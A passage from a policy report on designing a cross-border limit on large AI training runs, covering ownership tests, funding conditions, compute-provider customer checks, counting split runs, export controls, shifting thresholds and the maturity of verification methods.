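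Leakage could also be negative, meaning that limits on the leaders would slow research elsewhere too. Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, copying their products and training on their models' answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers in early 2025. If this learning accounts for much of the followers' speed, they will slow down once they have caught up and have nobody to copy. The six-month estimate covers only the time to catch up, and the MIRI drafters say it is unclear how long it would then take to get from today's best models to superintelligence.

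The opposing view is that a limit on AI training would leak less than a limit on laboratory work. A virus experiment or an embryo edit needs only a small team and a suitable laboratory or clinic, while the largest AI projects need billions of dollars, tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers, and buildings that an outside group like Epoch AI can find and measure. If an American company tried to move a forbidden project of this size abroad, the US government would almost certainly know and could refuse it the chips. There is good evidence that it would know, because Chinese companies' large chip rentals became public through newspaper reports and contracts even though nobody was inspecting the data centres.

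However, seeing a building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, since the same chips can answer customers' questions by day and train a new model by night. Visibility also protects only against projects that stay large. The visible runs now use hundreds of times more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rule aimed at them would have years of margin if efficiency improves threefold a year, but perhaps little more than one year if it improves 60-fold.

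The most useful evidence would be a regular comparison between the best models and the best that developers can train below a given threshold. If the gap remains wide, a limit on large runs would hold back the most dangerous abilities for a long time, and evasion would be easy to notice. If small models keep catching up within a year, as the 2025 comparison suggests, the limit would delay those abilities by only about a year unless research slows too. The comparison has to account for copying, because small models may be catching up only by learning from large ones that a real limit would prevent.

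Chinese chip production matters almost as much. At Horinger's present scale, China could not quickly take over the largest American projects. If Chinese chip factories caught up, the United States would lose much of its control over where such projects run, and an American limit would work only if China agreed to it.

How much a leak matters also depends on the purpose of the restriction. If governments want a year to improve safety tests, a national rule that delays the leading model by six months helps, even if every rival continues. If the danger is that anyone builds a superintelligence even once, a small leak could be too much. The MIRI drafters hold this second view, which is why they propose restricting research, though they describe doing so as normally a bad idea.

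## Which design features would make an AI restriction hold across borders?

A limit on AI training would hold best if it covered the developer, the companies it controls, the chips and the market together, and if the few countries that supply advanced chips all adopted it at the same time. Most of the legal wording already exists in export, grant or AI law. The tools for checking what a distant data centre is computing are less advanced, so for several years a regulator would depend on contracts, customer records, inspections and staff who report violations.

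Every design feature that helps an AI restriction hold across borders has drawbacks, and some of them affect researchers who never meant to evade the restriction.

Suppose country A requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's 2025 law on the largest AI models applies. A company in A would rather not ask for one. It owns a subsidiary in country B that has its own data centre, it can rent 20,000 chips from a provider in country C, and it funds a university laboratory in country D. If each rented chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run in C takes

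10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. The company could also divide the training among all three places.

### Who the rule covers

A rule that covers only training inside A misses all of these arrangements. American rules could still apply to Martin Cline's gene experiments in Israel and Italy because they also covered his university and his grants. An AI rule can likewise apply on several grounds. A could require a licence if the developer is established in A, if the chips fall under A's export law, or if the developer sells the model in A, so a company that avoids one test may still meet another.

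The drawback is that the provider in C might have to satisfy two regulators, and C's privacy law might forbid it to send customers' records to A. It would help if A accepted C's licence as equivalent, as long as C uses the same threshold and shares what it learns.

A restriction needs an ownership test to cover the subsidiary in B, which is legally a foreign company. Separately established foreign subsidiaries of American firms fell outside the "U.S. person" rules of 2022 for the same reason. Such tests are now common. The American chip controls take into account where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and California's law adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own to determine whether the strictest duties apply, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

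If a restriction covers only majority-owned subsidiaries, a company can sell 51% of its subsidiary to a friendly investor and go on directing it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an American financial rule that counts anyone who owns 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it as a beneficial owner. A 25% test is harder to avoid, but an investor with a 30% stake might then have to answer for a training run it had no power to stop. Control is the better test for a training limit, and majority ownership should count as automatic proof of control.

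### Money and partners

The company neither owns nor runs the laboratory in country D, so country A has to attach its rule to the money or help the company gives. Grant conditions can pass down to everyone who receives part of the money. EU research grants bind every participant in a project, but a grantee may fail to pass on a required condition. NIH concluded that EcoHealth's contract with the Wuhan institute lacked the required clause on access to records.

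An AI licence could similarly bar its holder from paying for anyone else's training run above the threshold, or supplying it with chips, weights or unpublished methods, unless the recipient accepted the same limits, kept records and put the same terms into its own contracts. That last duty is necessary because some American money reached Wuhan through two organisations in turn, and federal reporting rules covered only the first payment. The terms should bind only those who run the training or provide the computing, because applying them to every supplier would burden firms that merely label data.

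Even with such a contract, A's regulator would depend on the company to enforce it. NIH's linked grants avoid that problem by giving each foreign partner its own agreement with the agency. A could refuse a licence until the provider in C and the laboratory in D had signed agreements with the regulator that allow inspections. NIH asked for the Wuhan notebooks only after the payments had stopped, so the regulator should also collect training records during the run. Some universities will refuse inspection by a foreign government, and the company will then have to fund someone else.

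D's government might buy the computing itself, while the company contributes only researchers. A funding condition would not cover this, but a reporting duty would. The 2026 American policy on risky biology requires universities to report some work that other funders pay for. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to report every run above a lower level, perhaps 10²⁵ operations, to which it contributes staff, weights or unpublished methods, whoever pays.

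Reporting is less burdensome than a ban and gives the regulator a list of runs to examine. But partners may object to a foreign government holding their plans, and a company that wants to hide a run won't report it. The regulator therefore needs something to check the reports against, and compute providers' records are the best candidate.

### Who decides whether a run counts

In 2016 NIAID relied largely on EcoHealth's own account when it decided whether the pause on risky virus research applied. A count of computing operations is easier to judge than the danger of an experiment, but it also comes from the developer. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report, and have no independent technical way to check them or to confirm that developers have disclosed every run.

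The EU at least leaves the final decision to the European Commission rather than the developer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ operations or the provider expects it to, and must explain how it made the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider may argue that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities that the law presumes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the provider bears the burden of proof, and that if the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic risk from the day it met the legal conditions. Disputing the classification therefore does not delay it.

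Developers must get a licence before a run starts, so A's version would need an independent body to classify planned runs and audit a sample of those that developers report as just below the threshold. The law should set a minimum sample size, which the American policy on risky biology does not.

Outside review also takes time. A deadline would limit the delay, but A must then decide what happens when the reviewers miss it. If the run may go ahead by default, as American drug trials can after 30 days, an overworked office will let risky runs through. If the run has to wait, the shortage of staff will delay lawful developers.

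### Customer checks by compute providers

The provider in C knows more about the run than any government does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that compute providers already collect a wide range of information about their customers and how they use chips, for billing and maintaining the service. Some of this information can show what the chips are doing. Ansari cites a study in which software used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

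Egan and Heim's proposal adds checks borrowed from banking. A provider would establish who ultimately owns the customer, what the computing is for, and whether the customer is leasing it to anyone else. Warning signs would include a large increase in use beyond the stated project, or evidence of training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models. Providers would also share information with each other to detect evasion.

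Since November 2026, data centres that use American chips have been legally required to investigate whether large customers are Chinese-owned. No country appears to require the same checks for large training runs in general. A 2024 Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers and be able to shut down a run, according to a California Assembly analysis, but it did not become law.

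The rental size that triggers checks can be based on the training threshold. A developer needs about 3,200 of the chips in the example to reach 10²⁶ operations within a year, so checking anyone who rents more than 3,000 would cover any single rental that could finish the run in that time. The 2026 chip rule is much stricter. Its limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations even at full speed.

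A customer could instead rent 2,900 chips from each of seven providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers track chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The run takes about 28 million chip-hours, so each provider would supply about 4 million. If warnings began at a tenth of the total, all seven would report the customer. The customer would need more than ten providers to avoid every warning.

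These checks cost providers money and reduce customers' privacy. When the US Commerce Department proposed customer identification rules for cloud companies in 2024, i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) noted that most of the trade group's members were small or medium-sized businesses. A rule that starts at 3,000 advanced chips would spare nearly all of them, unlike one that covered every cloud customer. The checks also don't cover developers who own their chips, such as the subsidiary in B.

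### Adding up a divided run

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among several providers to stay below a threshold. They think providers could sometimes detect it from network traffic, but that this would be difficult unless providers share information, and that work on detection methods is progressing too slowly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that spreading a run over small unregistered sites would be cheap at 10²⁴ operations but cost billions of dollars at 10²⁶, and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Splitting is therefore a much bigger problem for the very low limits in MIRI's draft treaty than for the threshold in the example.

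The November 2026 chip rule counts data centres together only if they are networked to work as a whole, so an operator may escape it by keeping its sites separate. A training limit can avoid this problem by counting all operations that contribute to one model, wherever they take place and whoever performs them. If B, C and D each do 4 × 10²⁵ operations for the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the company needs a licence.

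Training can also be spread over time. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* describes, warn that a developer could stay below a threshold by improving a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model after its first training, or using more computing when the model runs. Lawmakers have dealt with some of this:

| Law | What counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|
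| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Unclear whether later fine-tuning counted |
| EU AI Act | All work meant to improve the model before its release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic training data |
| California's SB 53 | Initial training plus later fine-tuning and other modifications |

The first two entries come from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) and the third from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. EU guidelines also count the original model's computing when a developer makes a smaller version of it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

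Counting all the compute used to train a model can be unfair to people who modify other people's models. Suppose a university takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds A's threshold, although the university contributed less than a fifth of it. Under the EU guidelines, a modifier normally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Freshfields. The university used 22% of the original compute, so it would be exempt. Several modifiers in a row could each stay below a third, so the exemption should not cover people who are working together.

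*Beyond Training* compares the existing laws and shows that no current threshold counts the computing used to run a finished model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this "test-time compute" has become more important to what a model can do. Counting training compute more accurately cannot fix this, so a rule based on the number of operations also needs tests of what models can do.

### Market access

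Country A could forbid anyone to sell a model there without a licence if it was trained above the threshold. This is the only wording that covers developers with no other link to A. The EU's version became enforceable in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

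Rules on sales don't cover models that a company trains abroad and uses only for its own research. California's law closes part of this gap because it applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a covered model. Sales rules also deprive a country's own residents of any products that developers choose to withhold, as when Meta kept some of its Llama 4 models out of Europe. A small country risks losing more from withheld products than it gains from compliance, so sales rules suit large markets best.

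### Common rules among chip suppliers

If the provider in C bought its chips from a country that shares A's rule, that country can refuse to sell it more. Few countries would have to agree, because four governments could control most of the supply. AI chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the only three makers of the fast memory they need, which are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

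To hold across borders, an AI restriction would need coordinated licensing as well as a shared list of controlled goods. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a list that included encryption, but each issued its own licences, and Germany approved sales that the United States restricted. Members that supply chips would have to promise not to supply a data centre that another member had refused, and to require the same chip registers, inspections and customer checks for every buyer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members help with civilian nuclear technology. Access to chips could be the equivalent reward for accepting oversight.

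A restriction adopted jointly by several countries would be harder to dismiss as one country's trade policy and would leave buyers fewer places to go. No such joint rule exists. The United States acts largely alone, through export rules that still apply to American chips abroad. Its November 2026 rule covers even chips that a foreign manufacturer has built into another product, with no exemption for small amounts, according to Morrison Foerster.

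The burden falls mostly on countries that buy chips but have no say in the terms, such as Malaysia under the American rule. Approving data centres in advance can reduce the burden on lawful buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a programme the United States opened in October 2024 that let data centres meeting strict security standards receive chips under one general authorisation.

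### Thresholds that change on a schedule

As training methods improve, the company in A could train the same model below the threshold, so it would not need to go abroad. But Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the purpose of the law. A law meant to supervise only the leading companies has to raise its threshold as they grow, while a law meant to stop a particular dangerous ability has to lower it, because each year more developers can afford to build models with that ability. Legislators should say which purpose they intend, or the review of the threshold will turn into an argument about purpose.

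Current laws allow revision but don't make it automatic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, and proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law every year (California Governor's Office, 2025), but legislators can ignore them. Germany's parliament moved its cut-off date for stem cell lines once, in 2008, and never again, which shows how easily a limit can stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

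In a stronger version of A, the regulator would have to test each year whether the best models trained below the threshold had any of a published list of dangerous abilities. If a model did, the threshold would fall to the amount of computing used to train it, unless the legislature voted otherwise. Developers would have to plan multi-year projects without knowing the next year's limit, so training runs already under way should keep the old one. As the threshold fell, it would also begin to cover universities and small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

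### The example under seven wordings

The first five wordings in the table build on one another, and the last two stand alone. A split run means 4 × 10²⁵ operations in each country, all for the same model.

| A requires a licence for runs above 10²⁶ operations... | Subsidiary in B | Rented chips in C | Laboratory in D | Split run | Cost to lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. inside A | No | No | No | No | Companies that stay in A bear the whole burden |
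| 2. by a company established in A, anywhere | No | Yes | No | No | Possible conflict with C's law |
| 3. or by a company it controls | Yes | Yes | No | No | Subsidiaries may need two licences |
| 4. or by anyone it pays or supplies for the run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some universities will refuse the terms and lose the money |
| 5. counting all operations for one model together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers must record a model's whole history; modifiers need an exemption |
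| 6. in any data centre that uses chips under A's export law, which must check large customers | If its chips are covered | If its chips are covered | If its chips are covered | Only if operators share records | Every large customer must identify itself and its purpose |
| 7. if anyone sells the model in A | If sold in A | If sold in A | If sold in A | If sold in A | A's users lose some models; developers with no other link to A must apply |

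The first wording burdens foreign partners least and is the easiest to avoid. The third closes the most obvious gaps with little burden on anyone outside the company's own group. Adding the laboratory in D begins to hinder ordinary research, but the words "for the run" limit the harm by excluding general donations to the university and joint papers on small models. They also exclude a donation that frees the university's own money for the run, so the reporting duty would still be needed.

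The fifth wording nominally covers everything, but all of its evidence comes from the company and its partners. The sixth covers less, but it adds evidence from an independent source, the data centre operator, and also applies to foreign developers that use A's chips. A should adopt both if it has any control over chips, and add the seventh if its market is large.

At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, few lawful projects would fall under any of these rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argued in 2025 that only a few companies could train at the frontier, and that each did so once or twice a year. The number has probably grown since, as chips have become cheaper. At 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, the same seven wordings would affect far more developers.

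### What a regulator could check

The table assumes that A can find out what happened in B, C and D. Some methods for doing this exist, but others are only designs. The ratings below come mainly from Ansari, who sorted 20 methods by how ready they are. The entries on staff and on attached devices come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

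| Method | What it could reveal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | In use, but each provider sees only its own customers |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now; needs many staff |
| Satellite images and power data | An undeclared large data centre | In use; unreliable for small sites |
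| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | A hidden run or a false report | Could start soon; effectiveness unknown |
| Timing of signals to and from a chip | Whether a chip is in the country its owner claims | Possible soon; proposed |
| Devices attached to chips that record network traffic or power | Whether the declared training is what took place | Proposed; technical problems unsolved |
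| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Proposed; no working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared run | Proposed; no secure and efficient method |
| Chips that train only with several governments' approval | Nothing, but they would block an unapproved run | An idea without a prototype |

The timing method is one repair that may soon be practical. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and writes that Nvidia's H100 already has the security features the method needs. The method would help detect smuggling, but it would not show whether a chip in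 a permitted country is training a forbidden model.

Meters built into chips would measure training directly but are years away. One estimate is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. Ansari's main finding is that the methods most useful for an international treaty are the least developed. Chip production may spread to more countries in the meantime, making it harder to insist on the new features.

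Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers used declared computing as they claim, and that nobody has large amounts of undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent sources of evidence, three from devices in or attached to chips and three from people. The whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to fool the devices until much more research is done. In the example, A could therefore learn quite early that a large run was taking place in C, but for several years it would have trouble proving exactly how many operations the run used.

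Undeclared computing is the harder problem in the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that detection of hidden data centres would be the first part to fail as thresholds fell. Satellites can usually find a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, unless someone has tried to conceal it. One open-source classifier detected every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The 20,000 chips in C would be well above that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

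### States that will not cooperate

B's government might order its companies to ignore A's rule, or D might want the laboratory's model for itself. China has already threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 chip rule. A's strongest response is to stop supplying new chips, but that works only if other suppliers join in, and it does not bring back the chips already there.

Nobody knows where all of the world's leading AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that public sources can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 50 clusters of about 20,000 chips each, though there is no reason to think that most of them are hidden deliberately.

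A country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, would have to agree to the rule, and each side would have to be able to check the other's compliance. Both governments would have to allow inspectors, or devices built by a rival, inside their most valuable data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would confirm each other's enforcement.

### Enforcement capacity

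Nearly every design feature gives somebody more reports to read. NIH waited 22 months before asking for a missing report from EcoHealth. The EU has the most developed powers over AI models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

That may be enough for a few very large developers, but not for examining every subcontractor and foreign partner, so a regulator should not adopt every feature at once. Ownership tests, customer checks and a count by model would come first, because they concern few companies and produce comparable records. Reports on partners' work are worth collecting only if someone will read them. Regulators should also protect whistleblowers, as California's law does, since one engineer who reports a hidden run may save months of inspection. However, A's protection would not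 cover an employee in D who fears prosecution there.

### Harm to ordinary collaboration

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the system. They recommend limiting it to projects that use thousands of chips for months, using methods that keep models and data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any step that would shut chips down. A single government able to shut down everyone's chips would be dangerous, and few countries would buy chips that it could disable.

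Foreign universities are likely to be the first partners to withdraw, because they have the fewest lawyers and the least to gain. An AI rule could state that teaching, publishing and joint work on models below the threshold need no permission, except where the work forms part of a larger training run. It could also protect partners that asked the regulator for advice and followed it. Requiring the regulator to give researchers a binding answer within a month would prevent much of the kind of harm that six years of legal doubt did to German stem cell collaborations, if the regulator has enough staff to do so.
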